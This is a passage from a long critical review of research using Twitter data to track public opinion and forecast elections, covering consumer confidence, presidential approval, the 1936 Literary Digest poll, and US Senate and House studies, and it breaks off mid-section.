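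They then measured how often the two series moved in the same direction, which long trends affect much less. Chance would give about 50%. Daily scores moved together 47% of the time, weekly scores 52%, and monthly scores 70%. The monthly figure is based on only 23 changes, of which 16 matched, and that number fell to 14 when the researchers started each month on the second instead of the first. By chance, at least 16 of 23 changes would match about 5% of the time, and at least 14 would match about 20% of the time.

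Finally, they calculated the correlation for each year separately. It was 0.21 in 2008, 0.66 in 2009, −0.03 in 2010, 0.54 in 2011, 0.02 in 2012, 0.28 in 2013 and 0.41 in the first half of 2014. If Twitter's users or their habits had gradually changed, one would expect a gradual decline, but the correlation rose and fell from the start. In O'Connor and colleagues' earlier forecasts, tweets were a poor guide to consumer confidence until the middle of 2009. They hoped the later improvement meant Twitter was becoming more suitable for forecasting, but the correlation of −0.03 in 2010 suggests otherwise.

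Conrad and colleagues concluded that they had no evidence that the original match was "more than a chance occurrence", and they included their own earlier work in this judgement. They had not proved that it was chance. A correlation within one year is noisy, and it tends to be low when confidence hardly moves, even if tweets do reflect large changes. But the results for advertisements and irrelevant tweets are hard to explain if the score measured what people thought about the economy.

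Other correlations between social media posts and economic data held at first but did not last. Conrad and colleagues describe an index that Antenucci and colleagues built from phrases about losing a job, such as "fired" and "axed". The index closely followed new claims for unemployment insurance from 2011, but the two diverged in mid-2014 and had not converged again.

### Presidential approval

The case for a real relation is stronger for politics, because a tweet about a president usually makes the writer's opinion clearer than a tweet about jobs does. In *Public Opinion Polling with Twitter* (2016), Cody, Reagan and colleagues studied tweets containing "Obama" from September 2008 to November 2015. They averaged the happiness ratings of the words that appeared alongside his name, using a list of about 10,000 common words that people had rated from 1 to 9. The quarterly averages correlated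 at 0.56 with Obama's approval rating in the same quarter and at 0.76 with his rating in the next. They concluded that tweets predicted his approval three months in advance.

Cody and colleagues had far more data than O'Connor and colleagues and scored it differently, so this is a useful second result. But seven years contain fewer than 30 quarters, and the tweet scores and approval ratings both mostly declined. Presidents' approval usually falls over their time in office, so almost anything else that declined would have matched it. Cody and colleagues did not test whether the tweets improved on a forecast from earlier approval ratings.

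They also compared tweets containing "job" with the Michigan index, and found that the match became much stronger from 2011. Conrad and colleagues had found the closest match for "jobs" before 2012. The two groups used different words and different scoring, so their results don't strictly contradict each other. Still, it is hard to see why economic worries would show up in tweets containing "jobs" until 2011 and in tweets containing "job" afterwards.

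Pasek, McClain and colleagues (2020), in *Who's Tweeting About the President?*, tested how much of the match for Obama came from the long decline. They compared 120 million tweets with the answers of about 287,000 people whom Gallup surveyed between 2009 and 2014. The smoothed series had a correlation of 0.67. When the researchers subtracted the 132-day moving average from each series, the correlation fell to 0.18. The ordinary correlation within one-year periods also averaged 0.18, and it was negative in 28% of them.

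Pasek and colleagues point out that a trend can be informative. Obama did become less popular, and a measure that shows this has captured a real change. But pollsters would want to use tweets to fill the gaps between surveys, which requires information about changes over weeks and months, and the tweets provided little information about those.

The tweets matched the approval ratings of some groups of respondents better than those of the public as a whole. By combining the ratings of groups such as Republicans without a high school diploma and people with advanced degrees on modest incomes, Pasek and colleagues raised the correlation to 0.90, or 0.63 after removing the trends. But they chose these groups from 828 because their ratings fitted the tweets, and did not test the combination on data from another period.

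The link between "jobs" tweets and economic surveys may also be real but intermittent. In *The Stability of Economic Correlations over Time*, Pasek, Yan and colleagues (2018) found that the two matched mainly when the economy was volatile. The match did not depend on how closely Twitter users resembled the population, so weighting the sample would probably not have improved it. On this view, a financial crisis changes both what people tweet and what they tell pollsters, but in calmer times the two vary independently.

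### Telling a signal from chance

If tweets about a subject carry information about public opinion on it, they should match the polls better than unrelated tweets do. Ferg, Conrad and Gagnon-Bartsch (2021) tested this in *A Critical Evaluation of Tracking Public Opinion with Social Media*. They scored tweets containing "Trump" from January 2017 to August 2019 and chose the smoothing and lag that best matched his approval rating. The best correlation was 0.52, which many researchers would have called moderately strong. They then did the same for 497 everyday words and symbols as placebos, and 23 of these gave a higher correlation than "Trump", including "enough", "walk" and "17".

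That is 4.6% of the placebos, so "Trump" tweets outperformed most of them, and Ferg and colleagues acknowledge that there may be a weak signal. It would not have been much use for forecasting, because the best match came when the tweets were 30 days behind the polls, the longest delay the researchers allowed.

The placebo idea also casts doubt on a well-known Dutch result. Statistics Netherlands built an index of the tone of social media posts that correlated at 0.88 with its consumer confidence survey. *On two existing approaches to statistical analysis of social media data* (2019) explains that the index's makers tried several selections of posts and kept the one with the highest correlation. Ferg and colleagues add that posts containing the Dutch words for "the" and "a" had matched consumer confidence as closely as posts about the economy had.

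Forecasting new data can also separate the two explanations, because a chance match should not continue. Lehrer, Xie and Zeng (2021), in *Does High Frequency Social Media Data Improve Forecasts of Low Frequency Consumer Confidence Measures?*, measured the tone of tweets hour by hour and found that it greatly improved forecasts of consumer confidence for periods they had not used to fit their models. This is evidence that tweets can contain useful economic information, but it doesn't validate the "jobs" ratio, which is a different and much cruder measure.

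Researchers can also commit to a method before they see the results. *Validating daily social media macroscopes of emotions* (2021) used this approach for a survey of mood and found a correlation of 0.63 between the survey and Austrian tweets.

Shared trends can produce a high correlation even when the text is classified more accurately. In *Learning Inflation Narratives from Reddit*, Saito and Tsugawa (2026) trained small language models to recognise posts about rising or falling prices, and smoothed the monthly scores over three months. From 2012 to 2022, the scores correlated at 0.91 with the American consumer price index. But the researchers used the level of the index, which rises almost every year, so any score that rose over the decade would have correlated with it. They also tested whether adding past Reddit scores improved predictions made from past prices, and report that the scores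 often moved before prices did. This test is more informative than the correlation, but it can also give misleading results unless researchers first remove the trends.

The most direct test would be to compare the tweets and survey answers of the same people, as Pasek and colleagues recommend. It would show whether someone whose tweets about the president become more negative also comes to disapprove of him. Such data are hard to get because many respondents refuse to let researchers link their accounts to their answers, and few of those who agree will have tweeted about the subject.

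## Repeating the methods on American elections of 2008 and 2010

O'Connor and colleagues compared tweets about Barack Obama with the 2008 election polls and found that the tone of the tweets did not match his support. Gayo-Avello (2011), in *Don't Turn Social Media Into Another 'Literary Digest' Poll*, studied the same election by inferring how each user would vote and adding up the votes by state, which let him check the individual guesses as well as the totals.

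### Guessing how each user voted

Gayo-Avello began collecting tweets shortly after the 2008 election, searching county by county for the names of the two presidential candidates and their running mates. Twitter limited the number of searches, so he concentrated on California, Texas and six swing states. He collected about 250,000 tweets, posted by 20,000 users between June and November 2008. He later dropped Montana, where he had found only 105 users.

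The number of users in each state had a correlation of 0.99 with the state's population. This shows that the sample was spread across the states in the right proportions, but it doesn't measure the users' politics.

He tried four ways of assigning each user a vote. He checked them against TwitVote, a website that had asked people to tweet their vote on election day. About 2,000 of his users had done so, and 86.6% of them had voted for Obama.

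| Method | Whom the user is assumed to vote for | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Mention count | The candidate named more often | 50.7% |
| Polarity lexicon | The candidate with the better score from positive and negative words | 61.9% |
| Vote & Flip | The same, with rules for negation | 50.6% |
| Semantic orientation | The candidate favoured by phrases learned from users who had stated their voting intentions | 36.7% |

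Of these users, 86.6% had voted for Obama. Guessing each user's vote at random in that proportion would have been right 76.8% of the time (0.866² + 0.134²), more often than any of the four methods. Labelling everyone an Obama voter would have been right 86.6% of the time.

The more elaborate methods were no better than the simple ones. Semantic orientation learned some phrases that clearly express a choice, such as "I'm voting", but also many that were merely in the news. It treated "poll Obama" as a sign of support for Obama and "McCain ad" as a sign of opposition to McCain. Its published precision figures imply that it assigned more than 70% of the TwitVote users to McCain, though only 13.4% of them voted for him.

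Gayo-Avello chose the polarity lexicon for his forecasts because it had the highest accuracy. He acknowledged that no real application could rely on it, since only 17.7% of the people it labelled McCain voters had voted for McCain. He continued with it to learn from the failure.

### The state forecasts

| State | Obama's share of the vote | Forecast from tweets | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
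| California | 62.3% | 62.7% | 0.4 |
| Florida | 51.4% | 66.2% | 14.8 |
| Indiana | 50.5% | 64.7% | 14.2 |
| Missouri | 50.1% | 68.1% | 18.0 |
| North Carolina | 50.2% | 66.6% | 16.4 |
| Ohio | 52.3% | 59.8% | 7.5 |
| Texas | 44.1% | 64.4% | 20.3 |

The MAE was 13.1 points, and the forecasts had Obama winning Texas easily. Five of the seven were swing states, so simply writing down 50% for every state would have given an error of only 3.2 points. (McCain narrowly won Missouri, so the paper's figure for Obama there is probably McCain's share.)

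The forecast for California was almost exactly right, but probably by luck. Gayo-Avello's precision figures imply that the lexicon mistook about 36% of Obama's declared voters for McCain voters, and about half of McCain's for Obama voters. At those rates, forecasts of Obama's share could range only from 51% in a state where nobody supported him to 64% in a state where everybody did. His actual shares in California and Texas differed by 18 points, but the forecasts differed by less than two and put Texas higher. Most of the forecasts were slightly above 64%, so the error rates must have been somewhat different for users who had not declared a vote.

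The declared votes on TwitVote would have made a far worse forecast, with an MAE of 35.1 points. The sample leaned heavily towards Obama, but the lexicon misclassified many of his supporters, and its mistakes favoured McCain. The two errors partly offset each other, so the lexicon came closer to the result than the users' own statements did.

### Age, cities and silent Republicans

Gayo-Avello considered three reasons why his sample leaned towards Obama. One was that Twitter users tended to live in cities. In all seven states, more densely populated counties were more likely to vote Democratic, and in five of them those counties were also overrepresented in his sample. The exceptions were Missouri and Texas, which had the two largest forecast errors. California, where Twitter use was most strongly correlated with density, had the smallest. An excess of city dwellers may well have contributed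 to the lean, but it doesn't explain why the forecasts were worse in some states than in others.

Gayo-Avello also tested a correction for age. He found the ages of about 2,500 users by looking up their names and locations in public records. People aged 18 to 29 made up 23.7% of these users, compared with 18% of voters, and people aged 30 to 44 made up 54.5%, compared with 29% of voters. When he weighted the users to match the electorate, the mean absolute error fell only from 13.1 to 11.6 points. Some of that improvement may come from using a different group of users, since the original figure was for the whole sample.

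The remaining possibility was that Republicans used Twitter less, or were reluctant to discuss politics there. Gayo-Avello thought McCain's supporters had clearly tweeted much less than Obama's. He could not test why, and weighting by age cannot correct for the difference.

### The *Literary Digest* poll

The title of Gayo-Avello's paper refers to a famous failure in American polling. The *Literary Digest*, a weekly magazine, had correctly forecast five presidential elections in a row when it mailed ballots to about 10 million people in 1936. In the final count, reproduced on the educational website History Matters, the Republican Alf Landon had 1,293,669 votes and President Franklin Roosevelt had 972,897. The magazine printed these figures "neither weighted, adjusted, nor interpreted". Roosevelt then won the election with 61% of the vote.

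A random sample of more than two million people would have had a margin of error below 0.1 percentage points, but the *Digest* underestimated Roosevelt's share of the two-party vote by 19.6 points.

*"President" Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll* (Lusinchi, 2012) found that the magazine would have named the right winner if everyone on its mailing list had replied. Lusinchi used a Gallup survey from May 1937 that had asked people whether they received a *Digest* ballot and whether they returned it. After reweighting the answers, he estimated that Roosevelt had 56.6% of the two-party vote among everyone on the list, but nearly a third of Landon's supporters returned their ballots, compared with about a fifth of Roosevelt's. Textbooks usually blame the list itself, which came mostly from telephone directories and car registrations, because people with telephones and cars in the Depression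 were richer than average and supposedly Republican. Lusinchi estimated that 53.9% of people with a telephone or a car had voted for Roosevelt.

On these estimates, the mailing list caused 5.9 points of the error and non-response caused 13.7. The exact split is doubtful, because it depends on what 764 people remembered months later. In an earlier analysis of the same survey, the political scientist Peverill Squire attributed 11 points to the list and 7 to non-response. He agreed, though, that the poll would have shown Roosevelt ahead if everyone polled had responded.

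The *Digest* poll resembles Twitter more closely in Lusinchi's account than in the textbook version. Landon's supporters were angry about the New Deal and took the chance to vote against it in the poll, much as people with strong feelings about a candidate are more likely to tweet. The *Digest* knew how many people had not replied, but researchers who collect tweets about an election have no list of the people who could have tweeted and didn't.

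Gayo-Avello also had the magazine's earlier successes in mind when he warned of the "file drawer effect", researchers' tendency to publish methods that worked and leave those that failed unpublished. Because of this effect, a few published successes, such as the German count, are weak evidence that a method will work again.

### Six Senate races

Gayo-Avello, Metaxas and Mustafaraj (2011), in *Limits of Electoral Predictions using Twitter*, repeated both published methods on six closely contested Senate races of 2010. For the Massachusetts special election in January, they had 234,697 tweets, nearly all of those that named either candidate. For the other five races, in November, they found 13,019 tweets in a random sample of all tweets posted in the week before the vote.

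The methods needed slight changes to fit races between two candidates. The mention count excluded tweets that named both. The sentiment forecast used the same dictionary as O'Connor and colleagues but labelled each tweet as positive, negative or neutral. A positive tweet about a candidate counted as a vote for that candidate, a negative one as a vote for the opponent, and neutral tweets did not count.

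| Race | Democrat's share of the two-party vote | Share of mentions | Sentiment forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | 47.6% | 53.9% | 46.5% |
| Colorado | 50.9% | 26.3% | 63.3% |
| Nevada | 53.1% | 51.2% | 48.4% |
| California | 54.1% | 57.9% | 47.8% |
| Kentucky | 44.3% | 4.7% | 43.1% |
| Delaware | 58.6% | 32.1% | 38.8% |

The mention count had a mean absolute error of 17.1 points, and the sentiment forecast had an error of 7.6 points. Professional polls are typically off by two or three points, according to Gayo-Avello and colleagues. Forecasting a tie in every race would have given an error of 4.1 points.

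Each method correctly predicted three of the six winners, no better than tossing a coin. Six races are too few to prove that a method is useless, since one that is right 70% of the time would still get three or fewer races right in about a quarter of such tests. The sizes of the errors are more informative. In Kentucky, counting mentions predicted the right winner but put the Democrat's share of the vote below 5%, when he received 44%.

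In Massachusetts, the Republican Scott Brown beat the Democrat Martha Coakley. Over the whole collection, Coakley had 46.7% of the mentions, within a point of her 47.6% of the vote. But the collection ran until the day after the election:

| Period | Coakley's share of mentions |
|---|---|
| Six days before the election | 53.9% |
| Election day (20 hours) | 49.9% |
| After the election (10 hours) | 29.7% |
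| Whole period | 46.7% |

The count from before the vote pointed to the wrong winner. It came to match the result only because people talked about Brown after he won. His victory left the Democrats without the 60 Senate seats they needed to overcome a filibuster, which threatened their health care reform. Researchers who analysed such a collection without separating the days before the vote from those after it could easily have reported a success.

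### Right for the wrong reason

The sentiment forecast for Massachusetts used only tweets from before the election and was off by 1.1 points. The researchers were suspicious of this result too. In a longer paper, *How (Not) To Predict Elections*, Metaxas, Mustafaraj and Gayo-Avello report labelling 2,259 tweets by hand, each from a different user in Massachusetts. The dictionary's average accuracy across the five kinds of tweet was 36.9%, compared with 33% for guessing among three labels.

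| Label given by hand | Scored positive | Scored negative | Scored neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports Coakley | 240 | 72 | 213 |
| Opposes Coakley | 70 | 67 | 105 |
| Supports Brown | 216 | 45 | 254 |
| Opposes Brown | 124 | 76 | 150 |
| Neutral | 249 | 82 | 296 |

The method was least accurate on tweets that attacked a candidate. It scored more of the tweets against Brown as positive than as negative, so it counted most of the attacks it included as votes for him.

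In the hand-labeled data, 875 of the 1,632 partisan tweets (53.6%) supported Coakley. Applying the forecasting formula to the dictionary's scores for the same tweets gives her only 47.4%. An accurate reading of the tweets would therefore have predicted the wrong winner, and the dictionary's errors moved the estimate close to the real result. As with Obama in 2008, classification errors made a forecast from an unrepresentative sample look more accurate.

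Metaxas and colleagues also compared sentiment scores with users' likely politics. About 14,000 people in the Massachusetts collection followed members of Congress on Twitter, and the researchers estimated how liberal each user was from the voting records of the members they followed. More liberal users tended to score higher on support for Coakley over Brown, but the correlation was only about 0.18.

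### A coordinated smear

Some of the Massachusetts tweets came from an organised campaign. Mustafaraj and Metaxas (2017), in *The Fake News Spreading Plague*, describe how someone created nine anonymous accounts within 15 minutes on 15 January, four days before the election. In 138 minutes the accounts sent 929 tweets to 573 users, linking to a new website that used a clip of Coakley out of context. The site falsely claimed she was against letting Catholics work in emergency rooms.

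New accounts have no followers, so the senders replied to people who were already discussing the race. Twitter suspended all nine accounts, but 143 recipients had retweeted the message to a total of about 61,700 followers. Science News reported that it was impossible to say whether the smear influenced the election.

The dictionary scored 344 (37%) of the 925 smear tweets as negative, 369 as positive and 212 as neutral. The forecasting formula would have counted these as 369 votes for Coakley, the target of the smear, and 344 for Brown, giving her a small net gain. If the forecast had counted mentions instead, every tweet that named only Coakley would have helped her.

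This attack was too small to change the forecast much. Removing 925 tweets from Coakley's total before the election would lower her share of mentions by less than half a point. But nine accounts carried out the attack in a little over two hours, and a larger campaign could change the forecast more. Counting users instead of tweets would limit each account's influence, but it would not stop someone from creating thousands of accounts.

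Metaxas and colleagues argue that this makes social media data unlike data from nature, because the people being measured may want to change the measurement. If newspapers reported tweet counts as a sign of who was winning, campaigns would have a reason to inflate them. People can lie to pollsters too, but they cannot easily get themselves into a random sample, much less be counted in it many times.

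### Whether errors in single tweets cancel out

O'Connor and colleagues had defended their crude scoring by arguing that mistakes about single tweets would cancel out over a large number of them. *Random errors* do cancel out, because they are as likely to push an estimate up as down, but collecting more tweets does not reduce *systematic error*, which pushes the estimate in one direction.

Suppose a share *p* of tweets support candidate A and the rest support B. A program misreads a share *a* of A's tweets as support for B, and a share *b* of B's tweets as support for A. It will then find, on average, that A's share is:

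**measured share = *p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*b***

The number of tweets does not appear in the formula. The measured share equals the true share only if *pa* = (1 − *p*)*b*, that is, when A loses exactly as many tweets through misreading as A gains.

Say A has 52% of the tweets, and the program misreads 30% of A's and 20% of B's. The measured share is 0.52 × 0.7 + 0.48 × 0.2 = 0.46, so A appears to be losing. A larger collection only makes the wrong answer look more certain:

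| Tweets | Average measured share for A | Margin of random error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 46% | ±3.1 points |
| 10,000 | 46% | ±1.0 point |
| 1,000,000 | 46% | ±0.1 points |

The same thing happened with the hand-labelled tweets from Massachusetts. The dictionary scored 910 of the partisan tweets as positive or negative, and 56.3% of these took Coakley's side. Of these 910, it misclassified 38.3% of the tweets on her side and 28.9% of those on Brown's. The formula gives 0.563 × 0.617 + 0.437 × 0.289 = 0.474, which matches the 47.4% calculated above. The error rate was higher for Coakley's side partly because it posted a larger share of attacks, which the dictionary handled worst.

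Even equal error rates do not cancel out completely. If the program misreads 20% of each side's tweets, a candidate with 60% support will still appear to lead, but with only 56%.

O'Connor and colleagues' method is easier to defend for tracking changes over time than for forecasting vote shares. If the error rates stay constant and add up to less than 100%, the measured share will still rise and fall with the true one, though by less. The measured share could therefore correlate with the polls despite a large constant error. But the rates may well change during a campaign, for instance if one side attacks more or its supporters become more sarcastic.

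Very accurate classifiers can have the same problem. *A Bayesian Approach for Accurate Classification-Based Aggregates* (Meertens, Diks and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a program that searches 100,000 companies for webshops. It recognises 99% of the 10,000 real webshops and wrongly flags only 0.5% of the other companies, but it counts 10,350 webshops, which is 3.5% too many. With a million companies and the same share of webshops, the excess would still be 3.5%.

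### Correcting the errors

Researchers who know the error rates can reverse the formula. In the invented example, subtracting 0.2 from the measured 0.46 and dividing by 0.5 (1 − 0.3 − 0.2) recovers the true 0.52. This correction requires a reliable set of hand-labelled examples, and it works badly when the program is barely better than guessing. The correction gives Obama more than 100% of the users when applied to Gayo-Avello's forecast for Texas. Meertens and colleagues describe a similar case, where a small test set leads to an estimate of −75 webshops, and propose a method that rules out impossible answers.

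Researchers now have much better classifiers, but they still need such corrections. In *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X*, Pournaki and Olbrich (2026) used a language model to search more than 17 million German tweets for those that portray opponents as enemies. They warn that counting the model's labels would give biased proportions, so they used 1,000 hand-labelled tweets to correct the estimates separately for each political camp. The hand labels were not perfectly reliable either, since the two researchers initially disagreed about 256 of the 1,000 tweets.

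Besides correcting misreadings, language models can help adjust for differences between Twitter users and the population. Cerina and Duch (2026), in *Artificially intelligent opinion polling*, had a model infer users' votes and demographics from their posts before the 2020 election, then weighted the results to match the population. Cerina (2025), in *PoSSUM*, did the same for the 2024 election. To reach people who rarely discuss politics, he used half of his search quota on trending topics instead of candidates' names. His final poll, of 1,054 X users, correctly predicted the winner in 50 of 51 contests (the states and Washington, D.C.).

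Predicting that every state would vote as it had in 2020 would have been right in 45, so this was an improvement, and a far better result than Gayo-Avello's. It is harder to tell how much of this accuracy came from the posts. The poll had only about 20 users per state, so the state estimates relied heavily on the statistical model that combined them. The instructions to the language model also included each state's 2020 results. Language models can also have systematic errors. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) reports that when researchers asked several models directly how favourably Americans viewed the 2024 candidates, the answers were biased in consistent directions.

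## Tweet shares in House races and forecasts made in advance

All 435 seats in the US House of Representatives are up for election every two years, so researchers can test a method on hundreds of races at once. DiGrazia, McKelvey and colleagues (2013) did this for the 2010 and 2012 elections in *More Tweets, More Votes*. They asked whether candidates with more Twitter mentions also received more votes, and whether this still held after accounting for the usual reasons candidates win.

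### The regression

The Indiana University group had a random 10% sample of all tweets from the three months before each election. The sample contained 113,985 tweets that named a Republican or Democratic House candidate in 2010, and 428,984 in 2012. The group excluded districts where a candidate had no major-party opponent, which left 406 races in 2010 and 389 in 2012. For each race, they calculated the Republican's share of the two candidates' mentions and of their votes.

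They then fitted a straight line to the 2010 results:

**Republican vote share = 37.04 + 0.268 × Republican tweet share**

On this line, a Republican with 40% of the mentions would get 47.8% of the vote, and one with 60% would get 53.1%. Tweet share accounted for 26% of the variation in the vote.

Incumbents attract more tweets and also usually win, so incumbency could explain the link between tweet share and election results. DiGrazia and colleagues therefore fitted a second model with control variables to estimate the effect of tweet share among otherwise similar races.

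| Variable | Change in the Republican's vote share (points) |
|---|---|
| Republican is the incumbent | 11.06 |
| John McCain's 2008 vote in the district, per point | 0.776 |
| White share of the population, per point | 0.129 |
| Republican's share of tweets, per point | 0.022 |
| Republican's share of mentions on CNN, per point | 0.002 |

The second model also included the district's age, education, income and sex ratio, none of which had a clear effect. It accounted for 92% of the variation in the vote, but the coefficient for tweet share fell from 0.268 to 0.022. Most of the original association therefore came from factors correlated with tweet share, such as incumbency and the district's partisanship. A Republican who received every mention would do only 2.2 points better than one who received none, which is a fifth of the advantage of incumbency.

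This study was still more careful than the earlier ones. It covered hundreds of races, and the researchers released their district-level data. They got much the same result when they counted users instead of tweets, so it did not come from a few very active accounts. But their 2012 analysis had no controls, because data for the redrawn districts were not yet available, so it repeated only the simple association. In the 2010 data, most of that association had disappeared once they added controls.

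DiGrazia and colleagues offered two explanations for why mentions might correlate with votes even when many of the tweets are hostile. People may be more likely to name things they like, or strong candidates may attract attention from both supporters and opponents. If the second explanation is right, the count measures how strong a candidate seems, which may differ from how many people support them. Inside Elections' *A Final Comment on Twitter and Election Forecasting* reports that Fabio Rojas, one of the four researchers, defended the idea on television by saying that "people don't like to talk about losers". But German Twitter users did talk about the FDP in 2013, when it was about to drop out of parliament.

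### "404 out of 406"

Rojas made much larger claims in the Washington Post in August 2013. He wrote that Twitter data had predicted the winner in "404 out of 406 competitive races", according to *No, You Can’t Predict US Congressional Election Outcomes with Tweet Shares* (Nagler, 2013). National Journal repeated the figure (quoted in Political Wire, 2013). In the same Post article, Rojas predicted that social media would "undermine the polling industry" (quoted in MassINC Polling Group, *Twitter doesn’t have pollsters running scared*, 2013).

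Nagler, a political scientist, pointed out that the researchers' graph contradicted the claim. Each dot is a race, and many show Republicans who had more than half the mentions and lost, or fewer than half and won. He guessed that the number came from the full model, which includes incumbency and McCain's vote.

He was right about the model, and the number of races in the claim was also wrong. *Some analysis of tweet shares and "predicting" election outcomes* (2013), a blog post that quotes the claim as 404 of 435 races, explains that the full model matched the winner in 92.5% of the 406 races, or about 375. Adding the 29 districts without a major-party contest gives 404, which may be where the figure came from. The post also objects that the 92.5% is an *in-sample* result, meaning the researchers scored the model on the same races they had used to fit it. Rojas replied that the paper was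 an early draft they were already revising.

Few of the 406 races were competitive. According to Roll Call (2013), the Rothenberg Political Report had rated just over 100 House seats as "not safe" in 2010, and re-election rates had been above 90% in 19 of the previous 23 elections. Gelman (2013), in *The Tweets-Votes Curve*, suggested reversing the analysis and using candidates' popularity to explain how much people tweet about them. He thought tweets might be more useful for forecasting in races with many candidates or little other information.

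### A significant effect and a useful forecast

A coefficient is statistically significant if one that large would be unlikely to arise by chance when the true effect is zero. With enough races, even a very small effect can be significant. A forecaster also needs to know how much adding tweets to what is already known reduces the errors.

In the full model, tweet share has little effect on the forecast. Suppose the other variables put a Republican on 52% of the vote when the two candidates have equal mentions. The forecast would rise by 0.44 points if the Republican had 70% of the mentions, and by 1.1 points if the Republican had all of them. Tweet share can therefore change the predicted winner only where the other variables put the race within about a point of a tie.

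The direct test is to fit the model with and without tweets and compare the two versions on races that were not used to fit either. *More Tweets, More Votes* does not report this comparison. An earlier study of the 2010 elections by Livne and colleagues did compare accuracy with and without the candidates' own tweets. According to Gayo-Avello, the Livne model picked 81.5% of winners from outside information such as party and incumbency, and 83.8% when the content of the candidates' tweets was added. Livne and colleagues did their analysis after the election, as did DiGrazia and colleagues.

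### What a real forecast requires

In his 2012 survey, Gayo-Avello found no paper that had predicted a future election result. His first recommendation was that researchers make such predictions. Elections take place all the time, he wrote, so anyone who claims to have a method can publish a forecast and wait for the result.

Gayo-Avello's second recommendation was to compare the method with simply predicting that the incumbent will win, after first checking how well that prediction had worked in earlier elections of the same kind. Farrell (2012), in *It's tough to make predictions …*, agreed that incumbency was a better benchmark than those most of the papers had used, but suggested that political scientists' forecasting research might supply more demanding ones. For vote shares, Gayo-Avello later proposed comparing the method with a prediction that the previous result would repeat.

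Gayo-Avello also recommended that researchers define in advance what counts as a vote and justify the definition, so that others can repeat the work. He wanted them to check predictions against election results rather than polls, remove propaganda and fake accounts, and adjust for who uses Twitter and who turns out to vote. He admitted that some of this was very hard, especially accounting for people who never tweet about politics. Publishing forecasts in advance and choosing a fair benchmark are much easier, and together they would have ruled out most of the claims he reviewed.

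### Forecasting 2012 from 2010

Mark Huberty, a political scientist at Berkeley, met both conditions. Huberty (2013), in *Multi-cycle forecasting of Congressional elections with social media*, describes a model that he trained on the House elections of 2010 and used to forecast those of 2012. He released his code beforehand and published new forecasts every day before the vote. (He later corrected a programming error that had affected the last few days.)

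He collected tweets naming each candidate every day, for a total of about 260,000 across 313 districts in 2010 and 1.3 million across 369 districts in 2012. He tried to filter out irrelevant tweets, such as those about a sportscaster called Stephen Smith, who had the same name as a candidate in California. He then replaced the candidates' names with labels for "Democratic candidate" and "Republican candidate" and counted every pair of neighbouring words. He used a set of machine learning programs to find which pairs were associated with winning in 2010. Many of the most useful pairs identified the incumbent, such as "congressman" followed by the label for the Democrat. Others referred to issues such as health care reform.

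The benchmark in the last column is the rule that the party holding the seat will keep it. The 2010 scores come from races that Huberty kept out of the training data.

| Election and seats | Races | Model correct | Benchmark correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010, held by Democrats | 200 | 86% | 69% |
| 2010, held by Republicans | 113 | 99% | 98% |
| 2012, held by Democrats | 159 | 85% | 90% |
| 2012, held by Republicans | 189 | 90% | 91% |
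| 2012, new seats | 21 | 67% | – |

On the 2010 races the model was clearly better than the benchmark. In 2012, excluding the new seats, it got about ten more races wrong than the benchmark. Testing on held-out races from 2010 had not revealed the problem, because those races shared the same issues and national mood as the training races. Democrats lost almost a third of the seats they held in these districts in 2010. A model trained on that year may well have learned to underestimate Democratic incumbents, most of whom were safe two years later. Huberty thought that the model was still identifying incumbents correctly, but that the adjustments it had learned for political issues no longer worked.

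After the election he used the same data to test simpler methods, including a version of the tweet-share model. He predicted each district's vote from its previous vote, with and without tweet share. Tweet share was again statistically significant, but adding it raised the variation explained from 70% to 71% and reduced the typical error from 9.3 points to 9.2. When he applied the 2010 model to 2012, it did worse than the incumbency rule. The model picked the winner in 63% of the 2010 races decided by ten points or less, and in 53% of such races in 2012. Scoring the tweets with O'Connor and colleagues' dictionary added no accuracy in 2012 either.

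Huberty's counts also suggest that tweet share predicts results because it reflects which party already holds the seat. In 2012 the median Democratic candidate in a Democratic-held district had 585 tweets, and the median Republican challenger had 164. In 2010 the median Democrat running in a Republican-held district had only 18 tweets in two months. A 10% sample would probably contain only a few of those, so one enthusiastic supporter could change the candidate's share considerably.

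These results cover only one pair of elections, during a period when Twitter was growing quickly. Huberty (2015), in *Can we vote with our tweet?*, nevertheless concluded that every known method had failed when researchers used it for a true forecast. He blamed the data rather than the algorithms, and wrote that social media would probably never give a stable and representative picture of the electorate.

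Researchers kept using the word "predict" for elections that were already over. *Can Social Media Engagement Predict Election Results?* reports that surges in the number and tone of tweets "can predict election outcomes", based on nine Senate races from 2014 to 2018. Afonso, Rita and António (2024), in *Using Candidates' Tweets to Predict an Election Outcome*, found a modest correlation between Senate results and how much candidates tweeted about local or national matters. Caldarelli, Chessa and colleagues (2014), in *A Multi-Level Geographical Study of Italian Political Elections from Twitter Data*, could not conclude that the volume of tweets allowed precise prediction.

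### Filling the gaps between polls

Tweets might be more useful as a supplement to polls. Beauchamp (2014) pointed out in *Predicting, Extrapolating and Interpolating State-level Polls using Twitter* that even in presidential campaigns, state polls are sparse and irregular, and pollsters ignore uncompetitive states entirely. If tweets followed the polls closely enough, they could provide estimates for days and states without polls.

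Beauchamp (2016), in *Predicting and Interpolating State-level Polls using Twitter Textual Data*, combined 1,200 state polls from the 2012 presidential campaign with more than 100 million political tweets whose state of origin he knew. His model selected the words and phrases whose use rose and fell with the polls, so he did not decide beforehand which words favoured a candidate. The tweets also tracked polls that he had not used to fit the model.

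Beauchamp tested the model on new polls, so this is better evidence than the correlations for "jobs" and "Obama". The method also deals with selection bias differently. Twitter users don't have to resemble the electorate as long as their words change consistently with the electorate's opinion, because the model uses polls to estimate that relationship. Huberty found that such relationships did not last from one election to the next, but they may well last for a few weeks within a campaign.

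However, this method still needs polls, and if they all overestimate a candidate, a model trained on them will too. The model should also have to meet a stricter benchmark than a forecast made without polls. Suppose a candidate has 48% in a poll on 1 October and 50% in another on 15 October. A straight line between them gives 49% for 8 October, and tweets are useful only if estimates based on them are usually closer to the candidate's actual support than estimates made this way.

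Beauchamp published his results after the 2012 election, so they show that the approach could have worked in that campaign but are not an advance forecast. According to *Want the most telling presidential polling data?* (2016), he also hoped to extend it to local candidates, city services and countries with few polls. That would be harder because, without polls on the subject, researchers would have to assume that a relationship learned elsewhere still held.

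### Learning from labelled tweets

Ceron and colleagues replaced the word list with supervised sentiment analysis, which uses a classifier trained on labelled tweets. They applied it to tweets from the week before each of two French elections in 2012. Gayo-Avello compared their errors with those of two other groups that used supervised methods:

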